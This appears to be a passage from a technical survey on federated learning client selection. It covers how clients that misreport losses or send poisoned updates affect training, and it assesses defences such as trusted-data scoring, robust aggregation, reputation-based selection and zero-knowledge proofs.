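Random label errors do less harm than consistent ones because they are spread over many categories. If 80% of sparrow photos have wrong labels spread evenly over nine other categories, each wrong label appears on about 9% of the photos and the correct label on 20%, so "sparrow" is still the most common label. If the same 80% are all labeled "kingfisher", the model learns to call sparrows kingfishers. Lai and colleagues used random errors over as many as 600 categories, which is a milder test than the consistent errors an attacker would choose to damage the model.

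Tsai and colleagues also tested whether excluding bad clients helps. They applied sequential mislabelling to three or five categories on 80% of the clients, then compared random selection from all clients with random selection from the other 20%. In the runs they highlight, including the mislabelled clients significantly reduced performance. They conclude that mislabelled samples added nothing useful.

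Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in their CIFAR-10 test, where clients with label errors improved the model in the long run. The two results are compatible because the tests used different data. In that test, 16.5% of labels were wrong, compared with about 24% or 40% in the tests by Tsai and colleagues, where 80% of the labels in the affected categories were wrong in the same way. The clients that Tsai and colleagues kept also had examples of every category. Each client in the test by Zhu and colleagues had only two categories, so excluding clients removed more of what the model needed to learn.

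Excluding clients with unusual but correct data had the reverse effect. In another experiment, Tsai and colleagues gave 10% of clients correctly labelled data from only two, four or seven of the ten categories. Excluding those clients made training converge in fewer rounds but significantly reduced accuracy. A server should therefore exclude clients with many consistent errors and keep those with unusual data, even though both may report a high loss. Tsai and colleagues knew which clients had which kind of data, so their results show what a perfect filter could achieve.

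Tsai and colleagues propose that a server that does not know what data its clients hold score each client by the accuracy of its trained model on the server's own test data. They prefer this to asking clients about their data, partly because clients could manipulate their answers to get selected. The score fell as the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 90%. But it also fell when clients had fewer categories, and they acknowledge that the server cannot use it to distinguish the two problems.

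### Clients that inflate their loss

None of these experiments had clients report false losses to a server that selects participants by loss. The closest direct tests concern methods that weight participants by loss. *FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) tested two of them. AFL trains the model to do as well as possible for the client with the highest loss. q-FedAvg is less extreme and weights each client's gradient by that client's loss raised to the power $q$, so a larger $q$ gives high-loss clients more influence.

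Hu and colleagues divided the Adult dataset of census records between two clients. One held 413 records of people with PhDs and the other held the remaining 32,148 records. Both clients trained in all 500 rounds, and the PhD client added a constant to its loss. Adding a constant does not change the gradient, so the client still sent correct updates and only its reported loss was false.

| Method | Added to the loss | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for people with PhDs |
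|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 0 | 83.3% | 77.9% |
| AFL | 0.1 | 82.3% | 74.6% |
| AFL | 1 | 81.9% | 74.3% |
| q-FedAvg, $q=5$ | 0 | 83.3% | 76.8% |
| q-FedAvg, $q=5$ | 10,000 | 81.1% | 73.5% |
| q-FedAvg, $q=0.1$ | 0 | 83.4% | 76.5% |
| q-FedAvg, $q=0.1$ | 10,000 | 83.4% | 76.8% |
| FedMGDA+ | Any constant | 83.2% | 76.6% |
| Training on the PhD client alone | None | 81.1% | 72.8% |

The constants are much larger for q-FedAvg because it uses a client's total loss, while AFL uses the average.

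By reporting an inflated loss, the PhD client, which had 1.3% of the data, could make a model trained with AFL, or with q-FedAvg at $q=5$, almost as inaccurate as one trained on that client alone. At $q=0.1$, where losses hardly affect the clients' weights, the false report had no clear effect. The damage was small because the PhD client's data were good enough that a model trained only on them reached 81.1% accuracy. A client with bad data could have done more harm.

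A client that inflates its loss to get a model that suits it better can end up with a worse one. Under AFL, the false report also lowered accuracy for the client that lied, people with PhDs, from 77.9% to 74.3%, because it reduced the influence of the other 32,148 records and the client's own 413 were too few to train a good model.

Hu and colleagues' method, FedMGDA+, was unaffected by inflated losses because it does not use the reported losses. It computes its weights from the participants' gradients and looks for a change to the model that reduces every participant's loss. A server cannot choose participants this way because it has no current gradients from clients that have not yet trained in that round.

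In another test, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, one client trained in every round and multiplied its loss by a constant. This also multiplied its gradient, which inflated its update. The attack harmed every method that did not rescale updates to a standard length, and it harmed q-FedAvg most. FedMGDA+ rescales all updates to length 1, and the attack did not reduce its accuracy.

A server that ignores reported losses is still vulnerable to false gradients. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) tested MGDA, the algorithm on which FedMGDA+ is based, with ten clients on CIFAR-10. An attacker sent the reverse of one client's gradient with some noise added. Under this attack, MGDA's test accuracy was much lower than that of a capped version, although the two performed about equally well without an attack. MGDA finds the weighted average of the gradients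 with the smallest norm. The average of a gradient and its exact reverse is zero, so the model can stop improving. Rescaling the gradients would not prevent this, because the reversed gradient has the same length as the original.

In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) report a much larger effect from false losses. They trained a model on MNIST for 20 rounds with five clients, one of which falsified its reported loss. Accuracy was 41% with FedAvg and 84% with their defence, which compares each client's reported loss with its previous one. If the loss changes by an unusually large proportion, or stays high and hardly changes, the server gives that client's updates less weight for a few rounds.

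The 41% is hard to explain, because FedAvg does not use reported losses, so a false report alone cannot change the model that FedAvg produces. The dishonest client must also have changed its training, or the two runs must have differed in some other way. The experiment therefore does not show how much harm false reports do.

The defence also misses clients that multiply every reported loss by the same factor. If a client's true loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the change is 25%. If the client multiplies every report by ten from the start, its reported loss falls from 20 to 15, which is also 25%, so the trend looks normal. This matters for selection because Oort would give the same client ten times its true score.

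## Can the server check or replace the reported loss?

Oort's cap, pool and removal rule limit what a client can gain from a false loss, but none of them checks whether the loss is true. Other selection methods also rely on unverified client reports. *Distribution-Controlled Client Selection to Improve Federated Learning Strategies* (2025) proposes adding clients whose label mix is closest to the server's target. The paper acknowledges that a client can claim a near-perfect match to get chosen often, and it leaves a procedure for replacing these claims to future work.

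A server can compare a client's reports over time, score clients on its own data, measure the updates instead of the losses, or require proof that a client computed its loss correctly.

### Comparing a client's reports over time

The defence by Bhaskar and colleagues, called FL-LTD, looks for reports that change too much or too little. If client $i$ reports a loss of $\ell_i^{(t)}$ in round $t$, the server computes the relative change

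$$\Delta_i^{(t)}=\frac{|\ell_i^{(t)}-\ell_i^{(t-1)}|}{\ell_i^{(t-1)}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The server flags the client if the change exceeds an upper threshold. It also flags the client if the change is below a lower threshold while the loss is still above a set minimum. Without that minimum, the server would flag every client whose loss had levelled off because training was nearly finished.

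Flagging a client sets its memory counter to $M$, and the counter falls by one in each round without a new flag. Until it reaches zero, the client's update gets a reduced weight. With five clients and a reduced weight of 0.1, a flagged client has about 2% of the total weight instead of 20%. The counter is meant to handle clients that alternate between lying and behaving well.

Suppose the thresholds are 1% and 50%, and a client's true loss falls by 10%, from 2.0 to 1.8. An honest report passes. If the client reports a loss of one million every round, the server flags it because the loss doesn't change. If the client adds 100 to each loss, its reports fall from 102.0 to 101.8, and the server flags the change of only 0.2%. But a client that multiplies every loss by ten from the start passes, because its reports also change by 10%. If it starts multiplying later, its report jumps once, and with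 $M=3$ it regains full weight after three rounds while still reporting ten times its true loss.

The published test was an easy case for this rule because the dishonest client reported normally during a warm-up period and then reported abrupt spikes in loss. The test's accuracy figures also do not isolate the effect of false losses.

The lower threshold can catch mislabelled data, but it can equally catch correct data that stay hard to fit.

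FL-LTD also assumes that every client reports in every round. In the OpenImage tests, an average client would wait about 145 rounds between selections. An honest client's loss could easily fall from 4.0 to 1.5 in that time, a change of 62.5%, and the server would flag the client. A fairer test would compare the client's drop in loss with other clients' drops over the same rounds. The penalty counter would need to count selections instead of rounds, because a three-round penalty would expire long before the client was selected again. The server would also have to lower the client's stored utility, since FL-LTD changes only the weight of the client's update.

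Guided selection gives the server more reports from the clients it most needs to check. A client that inflates its loss may train 11 times before Oort's removal rule applies, so the server can make 10 comparisons. The server has nothing to compare the first report with, so the client can earn one place by utility before the first check. If the server caught every misreporting client at its second report and then excluded it, 100 such clients would take about 200 places instead of up to 1,100. Clients that multiply their loss by a constant would still take all 1,100.

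Checks that rely on reported losses can give dishonest clients new ways to disrupt training. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) selects the candidates with the highest losses, as power-of-choice does, and uses the average of all candidates' losses to judge the current model. If the average rises by more than a tolerated factor, the server discards the model and returns to the last approved one. Suppose 100 candidates each have a loss of 2.0 and the server tolerates a rise of 20%. If one client reports a loss of 50, the average rises to 2.48 and the server discards a good model. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this.

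### Scoring clients with trusted data

A server with some correctly labelled data of its own can test the models that clients send back. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *FOCUS*, combine such a test with the client's own report. The server measures the loss of client $k$'s model on the trusted data, $LS^k$, and the client reports the loss of the shared model on its local data, $LL^k$. The sum $E^k=LS^k+LL^k$ determines the client's credibility:

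$$C^k=1-\frac{e^{\alpha E^k}}{\sum_i e^{\alpha E^i}}.$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how sharply credibility falls as $E^k$ rises. The server weights each client's update by the client's sample count multiplied by its credibility.

Under this rule, a client that inflates its loss reduces its own weight. Suppose four clients hold equal amounts of data, three have $E=1$, one has $E=3$, and $\alpha=1$. The fourth client's weight falls from 25% to about 10%. If it adds 5 to its reported loss, its weight falls to about 0.1%. A server that combined FOCUS with Oort would therefore select the client for its high loss and then largely ignore its update. The same would happen to honest clients with unusual data, so much of the benefit of selecting them would be lost.

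Chen and colleagues tested FOCUS with very few clients, none of which reported a false loss. In one test, four clients held motion-sensor recordings of everyday activities, and one of them had random labels. FOCUS beat plain averaging by 5.82% in accuracy. In the other, three hospitals held recordings of hand tremor from 99 people, and two experts labelled the trusted data. FOCUS was 7.24% ahead and gave the least weight to the hospital with less experienced doctors. That fits the suspicion that the hospital's labels were worse, but its patients may also have differed, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data with a different distribution can look like wrongly labelled data.

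The formula works poorly with many clients. The fractions subtracted from 1 always add up to 1, so if 20 of 100 clients are equally bad, each can lose at most 5% of its credibility. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, the 20 would keep at least 19% of the total weight, compared with 20% under plain averaging.

Two methods from 2025 drop the client's reported loss. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) measures the loss of every returned model on the server's trusted data. It then splits the losses into two groups using 2-means, which starts with the lowest and highest losses as the group centres and assigns each of the others to the nearer centre. The server averages only the models in the low-loss group.

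A test of this method used ten clients with similar data, five of which sent harmful updates from round 15 on. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 65% under each of three attacks, compared with 67% without an attack. With plain averaging, accuracy fell to 32% when the attackers trained on wrong labels and to 2% when they reversed their updates.

Attackers could exploit the split by sacrificing one of their models. Suppose five honest models have a loss of 1, four malicious ones have a loss of 5, and a fifth malicious one has a loss of 1,000. The fifth malicious model forms a group of its own, so the other four are grouped with the honest models and make up four-ninths of the average.

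*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that would resist this trick. The server ranks the returned models by their loss on the trusted data and starts with the best. It then averages in the next-best models one at a time, stopping at the first addition that fails to lower the averaged model's loss. The new shared model is therefore at least as good on the trusted data as the best honest client's model, however many clients are malicious.

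The experiments used ten clients, with attacks from round 10 to round 50. In one attack, the malicious clients changed their labels consistently, and in the other they added random noise to their updates. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10 during the attack. A strong skew means that the clients' mixes of categories differed sharply.

| Attack | Malicious clients | FedGreed, mild skew | Plain average, mild skew | FedGreed, strong skew | Plain average, strong skew |
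|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.7% | 65.3% | 51.0% | 49.5% |
| Wrong labels | 3 | 63.2% | 53.8% | 43.5% | 34.8% |
| Wrong labels | 5 | 61.6% | 30.9% | 37.6% | 25.8% |
| Wrong labels | 8 | 52.5% | 9.4% | 17.4% | 13.3% |
| Noisy updates | 3 | 63.4% | 11.0% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Noisy updates | 5 | 61.6% | 10.8% | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| Noisy updates | 8 | 32.8% | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10.8% |

When clients' data were mildly skewed, FedGreed lost only a few points of accuracy even with half the clients malicious. When the skew was strong, three clients sending noisy updates were enough to cut its accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten categories. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that when each honest client's data are very one-sided, even the best individual model may make little progress on the trusted data. A noisy model can then score about as well as an honest one. FedGreed is still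 guaranteed to match the best single client, but that helps little when the best client's model is poor.

These servers also had unusually good trusted data. In the FedGreed tests, the server used half of the standard test set. For CIFAR-10, that is 5,000 images, as many as the average client held. Few real servers would have that much data so similar to their clients'.

### Rare clients score badly on trusted data

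Suppose the server has 5,000 trusted photos of birds, of which 10 show kingfishers. The client with 100 correct kingfisher photos trains the model and lowers the loss on those 10 from 3.0 to 0.5, which reduces the average over all 5,000 by 0.005. If training only on kingfishers also raises the loss on every other photo by 0.01, the average goes up overall, and the server ranks this client below one that taught the model nothing. If the trusted photos included no kingfishers, the server could not detect the improvement at all.

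*FedSV* (2025) describes the same confusion in tests with 20 clients, each holding data from only three categories. Honest clients with such data perform badly and can look malicious, so even weak attacks can do a lot of damage. The accuracy score that Tsai and colleagues proposed has the same problem.

Oort favors clients whose data the current model handles badly. Testing a client's model on trusted data, even a perfect set, would not measure this, because it shows how well the model does on data the server already has. A client whose photos closely resemble the server's own would score best and might have the least to add.

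The server also gets a client's score only after that client has trained, so it cannot use scores to choose among clients it has never tried. It could store the scores for later rounds, but they would go out of date, as stored losses do. Neither 2025 method has been tried with participant selection. In both sets of experiments, all ten clients trained in every round, and both papers leave partial participation to future work.

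Trusted data may work better for excluding clients than for ranking them. The server could keep choosing clients by reported loss but stop choosing those whose models repeatedly cause large drops in performance on the trusted data. If it checked each category separately, it would credit the kingfisher client for its large improvement on kingfishers. It would still need a few trusted photos of every category that matters.

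A server without trusted data could try to generate some. SafeFL, from *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), builds synthetic data from a series of past shared models and uses that data to detect malicious clients. Detection improved as the series grew, up to about 25 models, and still worked when the server picked a random fraction of the clients each round. But data derived from the shared model can hardly represent what the model has not yet learned, so clients with rare data would probably remain a problem.

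### Measuring the update instead of the loss

Lai and colleagues offer an alternative utility for clients that do not want to reveal even a noisy loss. It replaces the gradient norm of each sample in the ideal formula with the norm for a whole batch, which ordinary training already produces. A training step changes the weights by

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{k\in\text{batch}}\nabla f(k),$$

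where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the number of samples in the batch. The size of the change therefore shows how large the average gradient was. With one sample per batch, this gives the ideal score, apart from a constant factor.

With larger batches, gradients can cancel. If two samples have gradients of 3 and −3, each has a norm of 3, but their average is 0, so the batch appears useless for training. The Oort experiments used batches of 16 or 32. In the test by Lai and colleagues, this utility still beat random selection but did worse than the one based on loss.

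Scoring clients by the size of their updates was proposed for privacy, but it could also remove the need to trust a reported number, because the server receives the updates anyway. However, each update is the total change after all of a client's training steps, and steps can cancel just as gradients do. Twenty steps of length 1 add up to a change of length 20 if they all point the same way, but only about 4.5 if their directions are random. To score the steps separately, the server would have to rely on the client to report their lengths. Wilhelm and colleagues' gradient-norm filter has this weakness, since clients compute and report the norms themselves.

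A client can also make its update larger by multiplying it by ten, training with a higher learning rate, or training on wrong labels, which produce large gradients once the model is good. Unlike a false loss, an inflated update is visible to the server, which can shorten it before averaging. If the server computes utility from the shortened updates, this works like a utility cap, and all clients at the limit tie.

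A server that receives both a loss and an update can check one against the other. FedLAW, from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), adjusts each client's weight according to its reported loss and how well its update agrees with the rest. A low loss helps a client, so the attackers under-reported their losses. In a test on MNIST, 80 of 200 clients reversed their updates, added a little noise, and claimed losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. Their weights still fell to zero, by about round 28 instead of round 22, because the reversed updates disagreed with the others. A client that inflates its loss to get selected and then sends an ordinary update would show no such disagreement.

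Secure aggregation rules out most of these checks, because it stops the server from measuring one client's update or testing one client's model on trusted data. Clients would have to report the results themselves, and the server could not trust those reports without proof that they are correct.

### Proving that a loss is genuine

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware among the ways to verify a computation on private data. A zero-knowledge proof lets the server check that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it.

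*ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to reported losses. The server publishes the model, a loss threshold and a one-time number that stops clients from reusing old proofs. Each client computes its loss and, if the loss is below the threshold, sends a proof. With a small image model on MNIST, a client took about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to evaluate the model and create a proof of less than a kilobyte. The server took about 0.3 seconds to check it. Checking 100 participants one after another would take about half a minute, and the server could check them in parallel.

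This comparison runs in the wrong direction for Oort, where a client gains by claiming a high loss. The server would need proof that the loss is at least as high as the client claims. More seriously, the prototype proves only the comparison with the threshold. It does not prove that the client got that loss by running the model on its data, so a client could still invent the number. Commey and colleagues say that a complete version would take substantial engineering and could become too demanding for larger networks or weak devices.

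Other designs cover more of the computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), a client commits to its trained model so that it cannot swap the model later. It then proves the model's accuracy by running every sample in a dataset through the model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (2023) aims to prove that a client's new weights came from training the given model on its local data.

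Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) consider self-reported performance unreliable, so *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* uses proofs in client selection itself. The server trains a benchmark model on a small set of clean data and sends it to the clients. Each client trains its own model, proves how similar it is to the benchmark, and uploads its model only if the server ranks it highly enough. This saves bandwidth but favours clients whose data resembles the server's, much as FedGreed does. Wang and colleagues also assume that clients train honestly and leave proving this to other methods.

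Trusted hardware could protect the reported loss more directly. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without interference from the device's owner and can certify which program it ran. *SecFL* (Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) runs both the clients' training and the server's averaging in such environments. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) describes another system, TrustFL, which uses them to check that clients train correctly. If the same protected program computed and signed the loss, a client could not simply replace the number. This requires every client to have suitable, secure hardware. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) warns against assuming that these environments are secure, since researchers have reported several attacks on them.

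Certification can show that a client ran the right program but not that the client gave it good data, so Quoc and Fetzer go too far in claiming that it can detect all malicious clients. The client with 100 kingfisher photos and the client with 100 sparrow photos labelled as kingfishers could both validly prove a loss of 3.0 per photo. A dishonest client could relabel its photos before training starts and then prove everything the server asks for. It could also copy each photo ten times to raise its sample count.

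Wang and colleagues describe requiring clients to commit to their data in advance. This would stop a client from computing its loss on bad labels and then training on good ones. To get a high score, the client would have to train on the same bad data, and the damage would show up in its update.

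## What does inspecting the model updates add?

A client that reports its true loss can still send a harmful update. The server can limit the damage by comparing the updates in each round, but this rarely exposes a client that inflates its loss and then trains normally.

### The trimmed mean

With ordinary averaging, a single participant can move the model arbitrarily far. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a limited number of bad updates cannot control. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses one such rule, the trimmed mean. For each weight in the model, the server sorts the participants' proposed changes, discards the same number of the highest and lowest values, and averages the rest.

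Suppose ten participants each propose a change to one weight. Nine are honest and propose 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, which average 3. The tenth proposes 1,000, which raises the average of all ten to 102.7. If the server discards the lowest and highest values, the remaining eight average 3.25. But if a second participant sends 1,000 instead of an honest 3, discarding one value from each end leaves one of the false values in, and the average is about 128. The server would have to discard two values from each end to remove both, which gives an average of 3.5.

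A server that discards a share $\tau$ of the values from each end can tolerate bad updates from up to a share $\tau$ of the participants. $\tau$ must be below one half, or no values would remain to average. Within this limit, any bad value that remains lies between the lowest and highest honest values, so it can still pull the average in the wrong direction, but not arbitrarily far.

Trimming more than necessary makes the result less accurate. Yin and colleagues prove a bound on the error that, apart from other factors, is proportional to

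$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

where $m$ is the number of participants and $n$ is the number of samples each one holds. With 100 participants, raising $\tau$ from 1% to 20% nearly triples this sum. The proof assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, which is rarely true of federated clients.

Yin and colleagues split the MNIST training images among 40 machines and reversed the labels on two of them, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. A simple classifier reached 88.0% accuracy with correct labels. With the reversed labels, it reached 76.8% under ordinary averaging and 86.9% under a trimmed mean that discarded the highest and lowest 5% of values. All 40 machines took part in every step, so bad participants never exceeded 5%. They could exceed that share when a server selects only some clients for each round.

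### The limit applies to participants

In the running example, 100 of 10,000 clients misreport. Suppose they also send harmful updates, and the server uses a trimmed mean that tolerates 20 bad participants out of 100. The table shows how often a round would exceed that limit. The two middle rows assume that bad clients can fill only the 80 utility places.

| How the server fills the round | Average number of bad participants | Chance of more than 20 |
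|---|---|---|
| Uniform random selection | 1 | Practically zero |
| Utility cap and high-utility pool | 10 | 0.03% |
| Utility cap alone | 16 | 9% |
| By utility, with no defence | 80 | 100% |

With 80 bad participants out of 100, the trimmed mean can discard every honest value. If all 80 propose the same large value, the 20 honest values are the lowest. The server then drops those 20 along with 20 of the bad values, and averages the remaining 60 bad values. Trimming more would not help, because the server must trim less than half of the values from each end, which cannot remove all 80 bad ones.

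The cap and pool keep the risk in a single round low, but over 500 rounds a 0.03% chance per round adds up to about 14%. Oort's removal rule reduces this to about 3%, because a group that fills 10 places a round uses up its selections in about 110 rounds. With the cap alone, the group would last about 69 rounds and exceed the limit in about six of them. A single large excess value can ruin a weight, so the server should also restrict the length of each update.

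Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how many participants a server needs to stay within its limit. Let $\delta$ be the share of bad clients among those from which the server draws at random. With probability at least $p$, none of $R$ rounds exceeds the tolerated share $\tau$ if the number of participants $K$ satisfies

$$K\ge\frac{\ln\left(R/(1-p)\right)}{D(\tau,\delta)},\qquad D(\tau,\delta)=\tau\ln\frac{\tau}{\delta}+(1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-\delta}.$$

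For 500 rounds, a tolerance of 20% and a probability of 99%, the formula gives about 26 participants when 1% of clients are bad. In the capped pool, 100 of 800 clients (12.5%) are bad, and the formula gives about 485. The formula is a sufficient condition, so fewer participants may be enough, but the increase shows how much harder robust aggregation becomes when selection favours bad clients.

Training can also fail under random selection if the server selects too few clients per round. In a test by Allouah and colleagues on handwritten characters, a fifth of the 150 clients were bad. The server used a form of trimmed mean set to tolerate bad updates from up to half of the selected clients, but training still failed when it selected fewer than 30 per round.

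*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains why a better rule cannot solve this. When most participants in a round are bad, no rule that uses only that round's updates can reliably identify the honest ones. Under random selection, such rounds occur by chance, and the chance of having at least one grows with the length of training, but if clients are selected by utility without a defense, every round can have a bad majority.

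### Choosing clients by their past updates

Discarding a bad update protects the model but wastes a place in the training round. *Shielding Federated Learning* (Wan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and 10 places per round. In one run, the server selected clients at random and discarded every malicious update, which left about seven useful updates per round. In another, it selected 10 honest clients each time. The first model learned more slowly and ended with about 5% lower accuracy. The server knew which clients were malicious in both runs, so the comparison shows the most that better selection could gain in that setting.

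Their method, MAB-RFL, tries to get closer to this ideal by keeping a record for each client. The record has two counts, $B$ for updates that looked benign and $M$ for updates that looked malicious, and both start at 1. In each round, the server draws a selection probability for each client from a Beta distribution with these two counts, whose average is

$$\frac{B}{B+M}.$$

A new client therefore has a 50% chance of selection on average. After nine benign-looking updates its chance is about 91%, and after nine malicious-looking ones it is about 9%. The draws vary most for clients with short records, so the server keeps selecting some of them.

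Two filters decide which count goes up. The first looks for groups of attackers that send nearly identical updates. It links any two updates that point in very similar directions and rejects the largest linked group. This works because honest clients' updates point in quite different directions, even when their data are similar. The second filter combines each client's update with its earlier ones, rescales the result to length 1 and sorts the clients into two clusters. It rejects the smaller cluster unless the two clusters point in similar enough directions. The server averages the remaining updates.

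Wan and colleagues tested MAB-RFL with 50 clients over 100 rounds. The table compares its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of the median, which takes the middle value for each weight, and DnC, which removes outlying updates.

| Attack | Share of attackers | MAB-RFL | Median | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76.3% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Wrong labels | 30% | 75.6% | 68.0% | 67.2% |
| Wrong labels | 48% | 73.8% | 46.4% | 67.5% |
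| Small coordinated shifts | 30% | 74.8% | 52.9% | 74.1% |
| Small coordinated shifts | 48% | 73.7% | 10.0% | 40.6% |
| Optimised updates | 30% | 70.4% | 48.5% | 70.3% |
| Optimised updates | 48% | 67.9% | 10.0% | 60.4% |

The median should tolerate any share of attackers below one half, in the sense that the damage has a limit, but that limit can be high. The median lost 22 points when 30% of clients made small coordinated shifts, because the attackers stayed close enough to the honest updates to influence the middle value.

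MAB-RFL did much better, but Wan and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the attacks did not affect it on CIFAR-10. The optimised attack lowered its accuracy by more than eight points when 48% of clients were malicious. Wan and colleagues also designed that attack to beat a different defence, Krum, and then adapted it by having half of the attackers copy an honest client's update. The copying makes the honest client look like part of a coordinated group, so the server rejects its update and counts the rejection against it.

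The selection rule would need changes before a large system could use it. It does not fix the number of participants, so with 10,000 new clients it would select about 5,000 in the first round. One option is to keep Oort's ranking and multiply each capped utility by $B/(B+M)$. A client at a cap of 300 with five malicious-looking updates would then score about 43, while a client with a utility of 200 and five benign-looking updates would score about 171. But a client that inflates its loss to the cap and trains normally would score about 257 after five benign-looking updates, and so would still rank above the honest client. Records would also build up slowly in a large system, except for clients that are selected often.

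### Clients that earn trust and then misuse it

A client can behave well until it has a good record and then attack. Suppose it sends 40 honest updates followed by 10 malicious ones, and the filters classify all 50 correctly. MAB-RFL's counts are then 41 and 11, so the client still has a 79% chance of selection in the next round.

Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, address this by keeping a second record that covers only each client's last 10 selections. The server uses whichever record is worse. In the example, the last 10 updates were all malicious, so the chance of selection falls to one in 12, or about 8%. A client with a long bad record also cannot quickly restore its chances, because the server then uses the full record.

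A client that attacks only occasionally can still be selected often. If two of its last 10 updates were malicious, and a similar share of all its updates were, its chance of selection is about 75%. But each malicious update must pass the filters to do harm.

The other three parts of the defence work on the updates themselves. The server rejects updates that are almost identical in direction, then rejects outliers, then uses a neural network to correct updates that seem slightly distorted. The server builds its first records by having every client train in each of the first 10 rounds, which would be impractical with thousands of clients.

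Wan and colleagues removed each part of their defense in turn, again on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious. Removing the selection rule lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the attack. Removing the outlier filter lowered it by 10.5 points when attackers trained on wrong labels. The filters therefore provided most of the protection, and better selection added a little.

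Selection also depends on the filters' results, so if they miss an attack, the server adds a benign mark to the attacker's record and becomes more likely to choose that client again. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well when attackers are in the majority, and they give no theoretical guarantee.

### Favouring clients whose updates helped

A server can look for clients that have helped instead of avoiding those that look harmful. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker that blocks messages from the clients with the most data on one category. The server responds by selecting the remaining clients with data on that category more often.

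To find them, the server keeps some labelled samples of the category. Whenever a client trains, the server measures how much the client's model lowers the loss on these samples, compared with the model the client started from. It averages each client's results over time and doubles the selection probability of those with the best averages. The favoured group's over-selection factor is therefore about 2, however useful its members appear. If 15 of 60 clients are favoured, the other 45 each keep two-thirds of their usual chance.

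Favouring useful clients works best when the server also limits the length of updates. In one test, 60 clients sorted encyclopedia articles into 14 categories, and 15 of them held articles from the target category. The attacker blocked five of those 15 and had five malicious clients send harmful updates, amplified tenfold. For one target category, accuracy fell from 87% to zero. Limiting the length of updates alone did not help, and favouring useful clients alone raised accuracy to only 5%. Using both raised it to 95%, which is higher than without the attack because the server was also training more often on a category that few clients held.

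Unlike the trimmed mean and the filters, the method can work with secure aggregation. When the server sees only the sum of the updates, it credits the change in loss to every client in the round. Over successive rounds, clients that are often present when the loss falls stand out. In Severi and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the server identified about six of the 15 clients with the target digit within 50 rounds, compared with 14 when it could examine each update. Under the combined attack, accuracy on one digit was 84% instead of 94%. Seeing only the sum made less difference on the encyclopedia articles, where accuracy was 93% instead of 95%.

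A server that uses such scores must still consider that clients may try to manipulate them. *ACE* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) showed that clients with poor data could manipulate five methods of measuring contributions to get high scores.

### Honest updates that look wrong

Robust aggregation can discard the updates that guided selection was meant to find. Suppose the server selects three clients with kingfisher photos because of their high losses. To recognise kingfishers, the model needs to change one weight by 5, and all three clients propose this. The other 97 participants have no kingfisher photos and propose changes close to zero. A trimmed mean that discards 20 values from each end removes all three proposals, so the weight hardly moves and the model learns little about kingfishers, even though the three clients took up places in the round.

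A filter that feeds into selection would make this worse, because it could mark the three clients as malicious and make the server less likely to choose them again. Allouah and colleagues warn more generally that a rule that filters out outliers may discard minority perspectives. Severi and colleagues' method would favour the kingfisher clients instead, but only if the server knew to look for kingfishers and had labelled photos of them.

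The four-pronged defence appears to handle uneven data well. With 30% of clients malicious, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within about two percentage points of what ordinary averaging achieved without an attack, even when nearly all of each client's images came from one category. But each of the 10 categories was the main one for about five of the 50 clients, so none was rare in the way that kingfishers are. The server also did not choose clients for their high losses, and doing so would have brought more unusual updates into each round.
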